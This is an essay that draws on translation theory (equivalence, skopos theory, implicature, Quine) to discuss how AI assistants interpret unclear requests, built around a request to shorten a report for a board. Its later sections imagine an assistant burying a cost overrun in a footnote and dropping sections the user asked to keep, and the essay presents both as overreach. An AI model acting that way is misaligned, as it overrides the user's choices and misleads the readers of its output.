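# What translation theory teaches about carrying out unclear requests faithfully

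## What does carrying out a request have in common with translating a text?

A translator and an AI assistant both start from words that somebody else chose, and those words rarely settle everything the job requires. AI assistants are programs, built on large language models, that carry out requests made in everyday language, such as summarising documents, writing code, searching the web and editing files. Translation theory is the study of how a text in one language can stand in for a text in another, and of what translators owe to the people they work for. Translators have long argued about what to do when the words leave something open, and their arguments are relevant to how an assistant should handle an unclear request.

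Suppose a user gives an assistant a report and writes, "Cut this down for the board." The user may want a shorter version of the whole report, with the background and minor findings condensed, or a document covering only what the board must decide. Both are natural readings of the request. An assistant that guesses wrong can produce an accurate, well-written text that is useless at the meeting.

### What makes a request unclear

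Philosophers of language call a word ambiguous only when it has two or more distinct meanings, though people tend to call any unclear request ambiguous. The standard example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ambiguity* (2011) is "bat", which means an animal or a piece of sports equipment. Bach's *Ambiguity* (1998) lists vagueness and inexplicitness among the things that people confuse with ambiguity. "Bald", for example, has only one meaning but is vague, because some heads are neither clearly bald nor clearly not.

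A request can also be underspecified, meaning that it omits information the assistant needs to choose among several responses that look acceptable. For example, a speaker with sisters in New York, Kingston and Toronto might announce a visit to "one of my sisters". Every word is clear, but the listener can't tell which city the speaker is going to.

Both requests and texts leave out things that seem too obvious to mention. A customer who orders filet mignon in a restaurant doesn't add that it should be cooked, though the same customer would expect it raw from a butcher. The encyclopedia treats this as one more case of underspecification, which is logically fair, but a discussion of requests should treat it separately because the speaker would never think to fill the gap. The German translation scholar Christiane Nord (2006), in *Translating as a Purposeful Activity*, cites a similar gap in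 the work of an American journalist, who compares a tone of Mandarin to calling to shore "while wading into the waters of Maine". The comparison works only for readers who know that the water there is ice-cold, which an American writing for Americans had no reason to explain.

Requests to assistants often carry unstated standards too. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which sets out how the AI company Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave, calls these "background desiderata". For example, someone who asks for help with code probably wants to stay in the same programming language, but might not mention it even when asked to spell out their goals.

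The board request is unclear in several ways. "Board" could mean a plank or a committee, but nobody will be misled; as the encyclopedia points out, an ambiguous sentence need not leave any doubt about what the speaker meant. "Cut down" is vague about length. The user also assumes that the figures will stay correct and that the original file will be kept. The main problem is an omission, because the user hasn't indicated whether to compress the report or select from it. One could argue instead that "cut down" has two meanings here, and it is often hard to tell an ambiguous phrase from a merely general one. The distinction matters little to the assistant, since the request has two readings either way, where a reading is one definite interpretation of a request or text.

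*How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (Wen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence on what people leave out of requests. It uses two weeks of conversations between three junior researchers and a deep research agent, an assistant that searches, reads and writes a long report with citations. The study compares the first and last wordings of questions that the researchers reworded after seeing an answer. In 176 of 203 pairs, the last version contained information that the first lacked. Of those 176 first versions, 45% lacked a limit on scope, such as a period or a place, 37% a precise technical term, and 33% a preference about the answer, such as its format or the criteria for a comparison. (The figures overlap because 21% lacked more than one.) The sample is small, and choosing reworded questions makes omissions look more common than they are across all requests, so the study is more useful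 for identifying what people leave out than for measuring how often they do so.

A good request states what is essential and leaves the rest implicit, so leaving things out is not in itself a failure by the user. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (M R, Cherep and colleagues, 2026) observes that a request that fixed every detail of a picture might have to be as large as the picture. Its example is a user who asks for an image of a family having breakfast without specifying the food or the wood of the table. If the image is an advertisement for a furniture catalogue, the table probably matters more than the food, but the words "a family having breakfast" don't reveal that. How much a gap matters depends on what the user wants the result for, which the assistant often doesn't know.

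### The translator's position

Translators face choices of this kind in almost every paragraph. *Exploring Translation Theories* (Pym, 2014), a standard textbook, gives the example of "Tory", the nickname for Britain's Conservative Party. A translator could keep the English word and insert an explanation, add a footnote, translate "Conservative Party" word for word, name the corresponding part of the political spectrum in the reader's country, or drop the word altogether. Pym holds that any of these could be legitimate, depending on the text, purpose and client. The translator thinks of several versions and picks one, often in a split second and without commenting on it.

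An assistant with the board report is in a similar position to a translator. It has to infer what somebody means by their words and then produce one particular thing. Askell and colleagues describe the aim in terms a translator would recognise, saying that the assistant should take a request "neither too literally nor too liberally". A user who asks for "a word that means happy" may want several words, so giving only one would be too literal. A user who wants an essay to flow better probably doesn't want its content changed, so rewriting the argument would be too liberal.

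A carried-out request, like a translation, can be hard to check after delivery. People often buy a translation because they can't read one of the languages, so they can't judge its quality. *Status and technology in the professionalisation of translators* (Pym, Orrego-Carmona and Torres-Simón, 2016) compares the client to someone buying a used car in an unregulated market, who has to rely on outward signs that the seller is trustworthy. Translators know more than their clients about their own skill, but clients usually know more about how they will use the translation. Translators are therefore better placed to spot errors of language, and clients to spot where the translation doesn't suit its purpose.

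Something similar is true of assistants, though not always. A user who wrote the board report can check the short version against it in a few minutes, but a user who asked for the cut because they had no time to read the report can't. The board members receive only the short version, so they can't see what is missing either. Wen and colleagues describe a worse case, in which someone new to a subject discovers only after reading a long report that their question lacked a necessary detail, and then has to work out what went wrong and ask again.

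When people can't check the work, they have to trust whoever did it. In lecture slides, Pym (2024) quotes the translation scholar Andrew Chesterman as saying that the profession would collapse unless every party trusted translators, both individually and as a group. Pym then asks what happens when there is no human translator and no profession. This is one of several points where the comparison with assistants may not hold.

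### Who is who

Nord distinguishes four roles in professional translation, which are the sender, the receiver, the translator, and the client who commissions the work. The client may be the sender, the receiver or somebody else, and may have purposes that neither of the others shares.

The client's instructions make up the brief. According to Nord, in *Defining Translation Functions*, a brief should state or imply who will read the translation, when, where and in what medium they will read it, and why it is being produced or read. Her example is a Spanish estate agent with unsold apartments in the seaside town of Cullera, who wants a sales folder in German, English and French. The readers are holidaymakers who already know the town, seem to like Spain and can afford a second home. They will pick up the folder free at the agent's office or the building site, and the agent hopes it will persuade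 them to buy. The layout and coloured pictures are the same in every language. A translator needs to know all this, and could not get most of it from the Spanish wording alone.

Nord likes the English word "brief" because it suggests a barrister, who receives the basic information and instructions and is then free, as the responsible expert, to decide how to carry them out. She also admits that many professionals work without a detailed brief, because they know from experience what a given kind of client usually wants done with a given kind of text. The brief "for the board" identifies the readers but leaves out the date, the medium and the reason the board is seeing the report.

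On the assistant's side, Askell and colleagues separate users, who take part in the conversation, from operators, the businesses or individuals that build the assistant into a product. An operator usually gives its standing instructions in a system prompt, a text the assistant receives along with the conversation and the user may never see. Users and operators are both "principals", meaning that the assistant gives weight to their instructions and acts on their behalf. The constitution uses translation to illustrate the difference between principals and third parties. When Claude translates a conversation for somebody, that person is a principal and the other speaker is a third party. Claude should still care about the other speaker's wellbeing, but it doesn't work for them.

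The following correspondence between these roles and the translator's is an inference from the two sets of definitions, not an official one.

| In translation | With an assistant | In the board example |
|---|---|---|
| Author of the source text (the text the translator starts from) | Whoever wrote the material the assistant works on | The user, or a colleague who wrote the report |
| Client | The user, within limits that the operator sets | The user |
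| Brief | The request, together with the operator's standing instructions | "Cut this down for the board", plus any instructions from the operator about summaries |
| Reader of the target text (the text the translator produces) | The user, or a third party who receives the output | The board members |

The comparison is inexact in places. Often the user is author, client and reader at once, as when somebody pastes in their own notes and asks for a tidy copy to keep. Then there is only one person to satisfy, and that person can clear up any doubt. In the board example, the roles can be split among an analyst who wrote the report, an executive who wants it shorter, and the directors who will read the result. Operator and user can also be the same person, as when a developer uses their own app.

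A bigger difference is that many requests come with no source text. A translator normally has a source text to interpret and a separate brief to follow. Somebody who asks for a name for a new café gives the assistant only a request, which the assistant must both interpret and follow.

### Four possible responses

Once a request or a passage has more than one plausible reading, an assistant has four broad options.

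It can keep the ambiguity by producing something that allows each reading. This is easiest to picture with an ambiguous sentence in the report. In "The directors approved the sale of the plant in March", March may be the month of the approval or of the sale, and the short version can repeat the wording. Keeping an ambiguity in the instruction itself takes more ingenuity. For example, it could produce a page of decisions followed by a condensed version of the whole report.

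Silent resolution means acting on one reading without telling the user that others were possible. For example, the assistant returns a shorter version of everything without comment.

When the assistant states its assumption, it also acts on one reading but tells the user which one. It sends the same short version, with a note that this version covers every section and that a paper limited to the board's decisions would look different.

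Or the assistant can ask the user before it starts whether the board needs a summary of the whole report or only the points it has to decide.

Wen and colleagues sort the behaviour of research agents in nearly the same way, into Ask, Assume and Unaware. Unaware covers agents that show no sign of noticing a gap. Silent resolution is broader because it also includes an assistant that notices the gap but doesn't mention it. The user can't tell these two cases apart. Wen and colleagues have no category for keeping an ambiguity, perhaps because doing so is seldom appropriate in answering a research question.

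A wrong choice can do much more harm than a wasted summary. OpenAI's Model Spec (2025), the company's published account of how its models should behave, gives the example of a user who says "clean up my desktop" and an assistant that deletes all the files. OpenAI wants its assistants to identify which actions depend on assumptions about the user's intent, and to ask "as appropriate". Under Anthropic's constitution, Claude should look for the most plausible interpretation, avoid piling up assumptions about what the user "really" wants, and ask in cases of "genuine ambiguity". Both documents largely leave the assistant to judge when asking is appropriate and when ambiguity is genuine.

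Translators have several ways of thinking about such choices. The oldest modern one is based on equivalence, which means that the source text and the target text have the same value in some respect, such as form, meaning or effect. According to Pym, all the later theories respond to the problem that equivalence can define translation but is not a stable concept. Skopos theory (from the Greek for "aim") starts instead from the purpose the translation is meant to serve. Nord gives the example of a Brazilian school report translated for a German university. The translation should remain recognisably a Brazilian report, with a note on the marking system, rather than become the equivalent German certificate. Translator ethics deals with what the translator owes the author, client and reader as people, which is sometimes called loyalty.

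In *Agentic AI Translate*, one of the few works that connect these ideas with AI assistants, Yamada (2026) argues that the vocabulary of translation theory can serve as instructions to a language model. In Yamada's prototype, the model drafts a brief with headings for purpose, audience, things to preserve and open questions. The user edits the brief and must approve it before translation can begin. Yamada has not yet tested whether this produces better translations. The prototype only translates, so applying the same ideas to a request like the one about the board assumes that carrying out a request is similar to translating a text.

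## Can the wording of a request settle what a faithful response is?

The simplest rule for an assistant, following a request's exact wording, has the same problem as word-for-word translation. A text has many features, a new version can't always keep them all, and the wording alone doesn't show which ones matter most. Translators have had the word-for-word rule since antiquity, and well-known translators have rejected it for just as long.

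In 46 BCE the Roman orator Cicero wrote of the Greek speeches he had put into Latin, "I did not translate them as an interpreter, but as an orator," according to an essay that the American Translators Association posted in 2018. He kept their ideas and general force and fitted the language to Roman usage. More than four centuries later Jerome, who translated the Bible into Latin, wrote that he too translated sense for sense, except in Scripture, "where even the syntax contains a mystery". He chose whether to follow the sense or the wording according to what he thought mattered in the text.

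The German preacher and translator Friedrich Schleiermacher put the choice differently in 1813. A translator can bring the reader to the author, so that the text still feels foreign, or bring the author to the reader, so that it reads as if it were first written in the reader's language. Schleiermacher preferred the first method and thought that nobody could mix the two. Pym doubts that translators keep them separate in practice. People who translate a résumé usually mix them, because rebuilding it in the local format takes too much work and keeping the foreign format would disadvantage the applicant.

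### Equal in what respect?

In the 1950s and 1960s linguists tried to say what any translation should keep the same, and equivalence became their central term. They were also answering structuralist linguists, who held that a word gets its value from its relations to the other words of its language. French has "mouton" for both an animal and its meat, where English has "sheep" and "mutton", so no English word has quite the value of "mouton". Strictly speaking, nobody should then be able to translate it, but people do. Equivalence theorists replied that a translator has to match what a word does in a particular passage, whatever its place in the language as a whole, so "mouton" on a menu can be translated as "mutton".

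Eugene Nida, an American linguist and Bible scholar, distinguished two kinds of equivalence. Formal equivalence means following the words and patterns of the source text closely, while dynamic equivalence means trying to recreate the function the words had in their original situation. Spanish speakers consider Tuesday the 13th unlucky, so "martes 13" could be translated formally as "Tuesday the 13th" or dynamically as "Friday the 13th", which English speakers consider unlucky. In a more extreme example from Pym, a translator working for Inuit readers, who know a lot about seals and little about lambs, might translate "Agnus Dei" ("lamb of God") as "seal of God".

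Critics object that replacing the lamb with a seal deceives readers, because it removes first-century Palestine from the text. A defender could answer that an animal the readers have never seen would mean little to them. Both sides understand the Latin, but they disagree about whether to keep the animal or what it stood for, and the words "Agnus Dei" don't decide that. Bible translators aren't consistent about this either. They traditionally leave "Bethlehem" as a name, though it means "House of Bread" in Hebrew, even when they translate dynamically elsewhere in the same text.

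Assistants face this choice in ordinary requests. Suppose a user writes, "Tell my landlord I'm furious about the boiler." The assistant could draft an email that says "I am furious about the boiler", or a firm, polite email that is more likely to get the boiler repaired. The first is formally equivalent to the request. The second may be closer to what the user hopes to achieve, though some users do want the landlord to know they are furious.

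### Finding an equivalent and making one

In *Natural and directional equivalence in theories of translation*, Pym divides theories of equivalence by their account of where equivalents come from. Theorists of natural equivalence assume that the equivalent already exists and the translator only has to find it, so the pairing should work equally well in both directions. Theorists of directional equivalence allow that translators create equivalents by choosing among several possibilities, so translating the result back may not reproduce the original.

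In 1958, the French linguists Vinay and Darbelnet told a story that illustrates the natural kind of equivalence. Driving from New York to Montreal, they found "SLOW" painted on the Canadian road, followed by "LENTEMENT". The French adverb means much the same as the English one, but signs in France use the verb "RALENTIR". They considered that verb the true equivalent because French speakers had arrived at it without translating anything. Pym remarks that Vinay and Darbelnet probably should have asked which word was best at making drivers slow down.

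Otto Kade, a translation scholar in Leipzig, proposed in 1968 that words and phrases can correspond across languages in four ways. The translation examples below come from Pym's account of Kade, and the requests extend his scheme to assistants.

| Type of correspondence | In translation | A comparable request |
|---|---|---|
| One-to-one | English "lion" and German "Löwe" | "Save this as a PDF" |
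| One-to-several | Spanish "competencia", which could be "responsibility", "mandate", "domain" or "competence" | "Cut this down for the board" |
| One-to-part | English "brother", because the Chinese terms specify older or younger | "Turn this hour-long talk into two minutes without losing anything" |
| One-to-none | "Computer", in most languages a century ago | "Write a job reference for my dog" |

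Kade reserved the term "total equivalence" for the one-to-one type, and his clearest examples were technical terms, which match because specialists made them match. Similarly, "Save this as a PDF" has a definite response because engineers agreed in advance on what a PDF is. "Cut this down for the board" would have a fairly definite response too if the user's company had a fixed template for board papers and the assistant knew it.

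Context can also settle a choice that the wording leaves open. English "key" may be "llave", "tecla" or "clave" in Spanish, but a translator usually knows whether the text concerns a door, a piano or a code. Wording settles many requests in this way, with help from unstated conventions and context. The hard cases arise when several responses remain possible and each keeps something that the others lose.

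### A sentence that can't stay both literal and true

Pym gives the example "The first word of this very sentence has three letters", which is true in English because "The" has three letters. The obvious French version, "Le premier mot de cette phrase a trois lettres", matches the English wording well enough but is false, because "Le" has two letters. To keep the sentence true, a translator has to change "three" to "two" by writing "deux lettres".

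A third option is to write in French that the first word of the *English* sentence has three letters. That keeps the number and the truth, but the sentence no longer describes itself. Pym asks whether a similar version of a Spanish sentence is a translation or an explanation.

Pym also tells readers not to try the exercise in Dutch or German, where it would be too easy. "Het" and "Das" also have three letters, so a translator can keep both the literal wording and the truth. The conflict therefore arises only in translation into a language where a literal version would be false, not in the English sentence itself.

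"Be faithful" is therefore an incomplete instruction, much as "be taller" is incomplete without "than whom". It leaves out what the translation should be faithful to, which here could be the wording, the truth or the self-reference. People often don't notice the omission because in easy cases one version is faithful in every respect that anybody cares about.

The report for the board could produce the same problem. Suppose it contains the phrase "the seven risks below" and the short version has room for four. If the assistant keeps the phrase, the sentence becomes false. If it writes "the four risks below", the sentence is true, but the directors may conclude that the company faces only four. "Four of the seven risks" avoids both faults by adding words that weren't in the original. Most users would probably prefer it because of how the directors will use the short version, which isn't stated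 in the request to "cut this down".

### What people mean but don't say

Sometimes the most important part of a message isn't in the words. Philosophers and linguists use the term "implicature" for what a speaker means beyond what they say. Gutt's *A theoretical account of translation* gives the example "There is a police car over there". Somebody whose car has broken down may mean "Let's go there and ask for help", while somebody driving with only one working headlight may mean "Let's turn off this road quickly before they see us". The literal content is the same in both cases. Even the literal content depends partly on context, since a hearer has to work out what the speaker is referring to, or how soon "soon" is.

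Pym retells another example of Gutt's, in which Mary says, "The back door is open." If she and her hearer both know that thieves can get in through an open door, the hearer will understand that they should close it. If the hearer then has to report this to somebody else, the hearer can repeat Mary's words or report the implicature, "We should close the back door." Either will do if the third person knows about the thieves. But if that person is thinking about children who need to get in after school, they will be glad the door is open, and only the second report is likely to get it closed. Gutt would still translate Mary's words and leave the audience to find out about the thieves. Pym finds this preference idiosyncratic and suggests that it may come from Gutt's concern with translating the Bible.

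An assistant often lacks the context it needs to tell what a user means. Suppose a user writes, "The figures in section 4 are out of date." Literally this is a statement, but it could be a request to update the figures, a warning not to quote them, or an explanation of why the report is late. The assistant can't choose among these by studying the sentence more closely. It needs to know what came before the message and what the user is trying to do.

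Acting on an implicature is risky too. Allott (2018), in *Conversational implicature*, notes that implicatures can typically be cancelled and are often indeterminate. Mary could add, "But leave it, I'm bringing the bike in," without contradicting herself. It may also be unclear whether she wants somebody to close the door, lock it, or check that nobody has come in. Likewise, a user who said only that some figures were old can fairly object if they find the figures changed.

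That doesn't make it safe to stick to the literal content. Gutt imagines a stranger who stops someone in the street and vividly describes his financial problems. If that person's friend later asks what the conversation was about, "Oh, he wanted some money" is a good report, even if the stranger never asked for any. A transcript would contain more of the stranger's words, but a friend who read it without grasping that he wanted money would have missed the point.

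Gutt also uses implicature to criticise Nida's aim of giving a new audience the same message the original audience received. In the Gospel of Mark, four men lower a paralysed man through a roof to reach Jesus. One person helping with a translation knew only steep thatched roofs, and assumed that a miracle had put the men on the roof. The translator could add that they climbed some stairs, but Gutt denies that such additions can always prevent misunderstanding, because what people can take from a text depends on what they already know. The same problem arises when an assistant writes for a third party. A summary that is clear to the user may mislead directors who don't share the user's knowledge.

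### Is there always one correct reading?

The American philosopher Willard Van Orman Quine argued in 1960 that even a simple sentence can have more than one correct reading, however much context is available. He imagined a linguist learning an unknown language without an interpreter. A rabbit runs past, a local speaker says "Gavagai", and the linguist writes down "Rabbit" as a first guess. To test the guess, the linguist asks "Gavagai?" in various situations and sees whether the speaker agrees. The linguist must also work out which answer means yes. If the answers are "Evet" and "Yok", the linguist can repeat the speaker's own statements back and note which word usually follows, since people tend to agree with what they have just said.

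Suppose a speaker of an unfamiliar language agrees to "Gavagai?" in exactly the situations in which an English speaker would agree to "Rabbit?" Quine held that this doesn't show that the word means "rabbit". Wherever there is a rabbit there is also an undetached part of a rabbit, so the word could mean that instead. A linguist who preferred that translation could make it fit by adjusting the translations of other words, such as those for "one" and "same". Quine concluded that linguists could write rival translation manuals that fit everything the speakers are disposed to say, yet translate the same sentence into English sentences that "stand to each other in no plausible sort of equivalence however loose". He allowed that translations can diverge less when a sentence has a firm, direct link to what people can observe.

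The linguist Noam Chomsky, quoted by Pym, called Quine's claim "true and uninteresting". Evidence always leaves more than one theory open. Linguists can write several adequate grammars of the same language, for example, and nobody considers that a special problem about meaning. A follower of Quine would answer that his claim is stronger. The rival manuals agree with all the possible evidence about how people speak, so there may be no further fact for one manual to get right. The two sides disagree about whether there could be such a fact, but neither view changes how anybody translates "rabbit".

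Quine's indeterminacy thesis also makes little difference to everyday requests. His rival translation manuals all fit what a speaker would accept or reject, whereas the readings that cause trouble for an assistant differ in what the user would accept. Reading "the report" as "the report's undetached parts" would not change which shortened version a user accepts, but a user who wanted only the board's decisions will object to a shortened version of the whole report.

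Quine's argument threatens the idea that every request has one exact, fully detailed meaning that a clever enough assistant could recover. A more ordinary reason to doubt this idea is that users often haven't made up their minds. An executive who types "Cut this down for the board" may never have considered whether to compress the report or select from it, and may only form a preference on seeing a draft. Until then, there is no correct reading for the assistant to discover. Even a single reading can have several good responses. Quine later put his thesis in terms of translators who all produce correct translations and reject one another's, which Pym thinks will sound familiar to anyone in the field.

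### Restating a request as a test

Quine's linguist learns by repeating a speaker's words and watching the reaction. Translators have a related technique called back-translation, in which somebody translates the target text back into the original language and compares the result with the source text. Pym considers this the simplest way to tell natural from directional equivalence. "Friday" has a natural equivalent in Spanish, "viernes", which translates back to "Friday". Equivalence is directional when a French speaker suggests using the informal "tu" ("On se tutoie") and an English translator writes "My friends call me Bill", because that sentence could be translated back into French in many ways.

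As a test of quality, back-translation can reject good translations and accept poor ones. "My friends call me Bill" may be a very good translation, but it probably won't translate back to the original wording. "LENTEMENT" translates back to "SLOW", though French road signs don't use it. Pym notes that literal translations are the most likely to pass, so a translator who cared only about passing would tend to work word for word.

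An assistant can do something similar by restating a request in its own words before it starts. In one respect this is a better test than the translator's, because the user can compare the restatement with what they meant, not just with what they typed. If the assistant writes, "I'll shorten every section to about a third of its length", a user who wanted only the decisions can object before it has done any work.

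However, the restatement has to be more specific than the request. "I'll reduce the report for the board" closely matches the original but is useless because it is just as ambiguous. A user could approve it with one reading in mind while the assistant proceeded on another. "I'll shorten every section to about a third of its length" would fail as a back-translation, since nobody could recover the user's words from it, but it would expose a misunderstanding much better.

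Even a specific restatement won't reveal an assumption that neither side thinks to mention. For example, a user and an assistant may agree on a plan to shorten every section while the user assumes the original file will be kept and the assistant intends to overwrite it. A user who hasn't decided what they want may also approve any restatement that sounds reasonable.

Finally, an assistant can describe the right task and then do it badly. Restating the request can't catch this, because it happens before there is any work to inspect, whereas back-translation starts from a finished target text. A closer counterpart to back-translation would be to give the finished board paper to somebody who hasn't seen the request and ask what they think the user wanted. If they reply "a summary of the whole report" and the user wanted a list of decisions, something has gone wrong. This would catch some errors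 in the work itself, but not the omission of an important fact. These points follow from how the tests work, and how often restating a request prevents mistakes in practice would have to be measured.

### What equivalence theorists got right

In the 1980s, many translation scholars came to see equivalence as a naive idea. Mary Snell-Hornby wrote that it presented "an illusion of symmetry between languages". Pym thinks this criticism was ungenerous. In his view, Snell-Hornby and Nord, who wanted translators to attend to the functions of texts, "somehow equated equivalence with literalism", although theorists had developed the concept to distinguish other kinds of sameness from the literal kind. Vinay and Darbelnet reserved the word "équivalence" for cases where the forms of two languages do not correspond. One of their examples pairs the English "bull in a china shop" with the French "dog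 in a game of skittles".

Werner Koller, one of the critics' main targets, distinguished five kinds of equivalence, including sameness of reference, connotation and effect on the reader. He thought that translators should choose among them according to the main function of the source text, so he was not arguing for literal translation. Pym suspects that the quarrel was partly about academic power, since scholars who could show that translation needed more than linguistics had a case for leaving the language departments. *European Translation Studies, une science qui dérange* (Pym 2000) also connects the debates over equivalence with the discipline's search for institutional legitimacy.

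Equivalence theorists also held that a translation can be literal in some places and free in others. The Scottish linguist John Catford argued in 1965 that equivalence can shift between levels within a text, so that a translator matches a single word at one point and the function of a whole sentence at another. Many requests call for the same mix. Someone who writes "Cut this down for the board, but keep the auditor's statement" wants most of the report treated freely and the statement kept word for word. An assistant that was literal throughout, or free throughout, would get part of the job wrong.

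These theorists were less helpful about what to do when two kinds of equivalence conflict and the source text doesn't favour either. Koller looked to the function of the source text, but a new version may have a different function. For example, the user's report may record the year's work, while the board needs a version it can use to make a decision. Pym observes that once a translator has several equivalents to choose from, the grounds for choosing must come from outside the source text. The German theorist Hans Vermeer broke with equivalence by taking those grounds from the purpose of the translation.

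## How far may the purpose of a request override its wording?

Vermeer argued in 1978 that a translation's purpose should take priority over the wording of its source text, and he developed the idea in a 1984 book with Katharina Reiss, a specialist in text types. The book appeared in English in 2013 as *Towards a General Theory of Translational Action*. Vermeer wrote the first part, on the general theory, and Reiss wrote the second, on cases where the translation should have the same function as the source text.

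Vermeer reasoned that translating is an action and that people act for a purpose, so the purpose should govern how they translate. Schäffner (1998), in *Skopos theory*, lists Vermeer's three rules in order of priority. Under the skopos rule, the intended purpose of the target text determines the translator's methods. The coherence rule requires that the intended readers can make sense of the target text, given their situation and what they already know. The fidelity rule comes last and requires only that some relationship to the source text remains once the translator has satisfied the other two, so the translator should change an accurate sentence if it would baffle the readers.

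Schäffner points out that fidelity to the source text can itself be the skopos, or purpose, of a translation. When a client needs an exact version, the first rule requires the translator to provide one, so ranking fidelity last does not give translators general permission to translate freely.

Vermeer wrote that translators must work consistently towards some purpose, but that the purpose "must be determined separately in each specific case". His formula for the skopos rule makes a translation a function of its skopos, or purpose, but somebody still has to supply that purpose. Similarly, an instruction to serve the user's purpose has no definite content until the assistant learns, or guesses, what the user wants the result for.

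### One agreement, three translations

Pym illustrates the skopos rule with a legal agreement. If the agreement will operate under the law of the readers' country, the translator may adapt it to that country's drafting conventions. If the readers only want to understand it, the translator may keep the form of the source text. If a lawyer will cite it as evidence in court, the translator may have to work almost word for word. A version that suits one use can be useless for another. For example, an agreement redrafted to local conventions is poor evidence of what the parties signed.

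Knowing that a text is a contract doesn't settle which version the client needs. Elena Ferran Larraz argued in 2010 that the purpose of legal translation is inevitably to ensure that the source text achieves its legal effects. Nord (2018), in *Skopos Theory and Functionalism in the New Millennium*, replies that some translations of legal texts are not meant to have legal force.

The purpose can also change which features of a text matter. Pym cites a real case in which a court had to decide whether a child had written a suicide note. The translator had to be exact about the note's wording, rather than try to recreate its feeling as a translator normally might, because the court would use the translation to judge who wrote it.

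Reiss gave more weight to the source text. In her scheme, a translator should get the content of an informative text right, reproduce both the content and the form of an expressive text, and put the effect on the reader first in an operative text, such as an advertisement. This works as long as the target text has the same function as the source text, which Reiss and Vermeer called functional constancy. They called the alternative a change of function. Examples are the note in court and a record of the year turned into a paper for the board's decision. After such a change, the translator can't work out the new text's purpose by studying the old one.

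Many requests leave their purpose unclear. A user who writes "Summarise this email thread" may want to catch up before a meeting, hand the work to a colleague, or complain about something in the thread. Catching up takes a few lines, but a handover needs every open task, and a complaint needs exact words and dates.

### How much detail is enough?

A translator who knows the purpose still has to decide how much to tell the reader. Hans Hönig and Paul Kussmaul, two German theorists whom Vermeer influenced, proposed the "principle of the necessary degree of precision", under which the translation's function determines how much information to give. Somebody translating a CV can't explain everything about a foreign Master's degree, but shouldn't leave an employer with no idea how it differs from a local one. Hönig wrote that translators can stop once they have given "all my readers have to know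 in this context".

Their best-known example, which Pym discusses, uses two English sentences about Eton. The first, "In Parliament he fought for equality, but he sent his son to Eton", is about hypocrisy, so Hönig's German version has "one of the English elite schools". In the second, a boy's father dies and his mother "could not afford to send him to Eton any more", so the German has "one of the expensive private schools". Each version keeps only the part of an English reader's knowledge of Eton that the sentence needs.

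Kirsten Malmkjær objected that the translator learns this from the sentence, not from the purpose of the translation, since the reader can already infer from "could not afford" that Eton is expensive. Pym accepts the point about these two sentences but notes that it doesn't cover texts like the suicide note, which need different translations for different uses. The British critic Peter Newmark complained that Hönig's versions underrate the readers and fail to tell them about an important institution. That depends on the readers. The name probably matters in a history of English education but may not in a thriller.

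An assistant can apply the same principle to the board report. Suppose the report mentions "Project Heron", the company's new payroll system. If the report says "Project Heron is eight months late", a director who doesn't recognise the name needs to know that it means payroll, because late payroll software is a different problem from a late office move. If it says "The head of procurement came to us from Project Heron", the short version can probably say "from another project" or leave the sentence out.

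However, an assistant often knows less than Hönig, who could add "expensive" because he knew about Eton. If the report never explains Heron, an assistant that describes it anyway is inventing a fact. The assistant may also not know which directors have heard of the project. When it has reliable information but is unsure whether the readers need it, including it briefly is usually safer than leaving it out. Reading a description of Heron they don't need takes directors a second or two, but if they never learn of the delay, they may approve the next payment.

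### Who decides what the purpose is?

The skopos theorists disagreed about who should decide the purpose. Justa Holz-Mänttäri, who published her own theory in 1984, gave trained translators the final decision on matters of translation. She saw them as experts in communication between cultures, who might advise a client or write a new text instead of translating the old one. But she regarded clients as experts in their own fields, and let them decide on specialist terms and the effect they wanted on the reader.

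Vermeer gave different accounts of whose judgement should guide a translation. One version of his rule favours the people who will use the text, since the translation should work "precisely in the way they want it to function". Elsewhere he wrote that translators should pass on the intended information in the optimal manner, and that they decide what is optimal. In Schäffner's account, the client's needs determine the skopos, while the translator decides what part the source text should play.

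Nord held that the client, not the translator, decides the purpose of a translation, and she defined a translation mistake as a failure to follow the client's instructions. Her principle of loyalty limits the client's authority, partly in answer to the charge that skopos theory makes translators into mercenaries. But when critics attacked a translation of New Testament texts that she had worked on, she replied that it fulfilled the purpose announced in its preface. Pym takes this to mean that she ended up close to Holz-Mänttäri, with translators doing what they see fit.

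These theorists weren't writing about AI assistants, but their answers would lead to quite different board papers. If the assistant decides as the expert, it can conclude that boards meet to make decisions, drop the record of the year, and reorganise the paper around the choices the directors face. Some users would be delighted, but the assistant can know how people usually write board papers without knowing this board, which may have asked for a record of the year.

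Letting the expert decide the purpose also makes it easy to overreach. Asked to shorten the report, the assistant might infer that the user wants the board to approve next year's budget, and move a cost overrun from the first page to a footnote. Each sentence could still be accurate, but the assistant would have turned the report into advocacy that the user didn't ask for. A user in a hurry might not notice, and would then have to answer to the board for a choice they never made.

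If the decision belongs to the directors, who will use the text, the overrun probably stays on the first page. But the assistant might also include a staff dispute that the user meant to take to another committee. It usually can't ask the directors what they want, so it would be overriding the user based on a guess about people it has never dealt with.

If the user decides, the assistant tries to work out what the user wants to do, and the user can correct it. This seems the best of the three for an assistant, because the user made the request and is usually there to answer questions. Even Holz-Mänttäri, who gave the translator the most authority, would let the client choose the intended effect. The assistant then uses its expertise to choose the means, such as the order of the points or the layout of a table.

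Some users give no purpose. Nord wrote in 2006 that clients who won't supply the necessary information have to "take what they get". In *Skopos Theory and Functionalism in the New Millennium* she quotes Matilde Nisbeth Brøgger, a Danish researcher who studied medical translators. Brøgger finds this attitude understandable when translators are short of time and money, but warns that it can lead to problems in leaflets for patients. The client often gets a text that could serve many purposes but doesn't fully meet its readers' needs. An assistant that answers every vague request with a general-purpose summary is likely to have the same problem.

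### When a guessed purpose goes too far

Newmark also objected that translators can only translate words, because words are "all that is there, on the page". Pym replies that translators have to work out both the sense and the function of a text from the information they have, much of which is in words. Likewise, an assistant's main evidence of the user's purpose is often the request itself, so it needs a good reason to set the wording aside in favour of a purpose it inferred from that wording.

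Suppose a user writes, "Cut this to two pages for the board, but keep every section." If an assistant drops four sections because it believes boards prefer short papers, it puts that general belief ahead of a specific instruction. A sensible limit would be for the assistant to use a guessed purpose to choose among the readings the wording allows and to settle details the user left open, but not to cancel anything the user asked for. Translation theorists did not propose this limit, though it fits Nord's view that the client decides.

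A purpose that the user states can carry more weight. If the user adds that the directors have ten minutes to choose between two suppliers, the assistant has good reason to compare the suppliers in a table, even if the report has no such table and "cut down" doesn't suggest one. If the stated purpose conflicts with another instruction, such as keeping every section, the user should choose between them.

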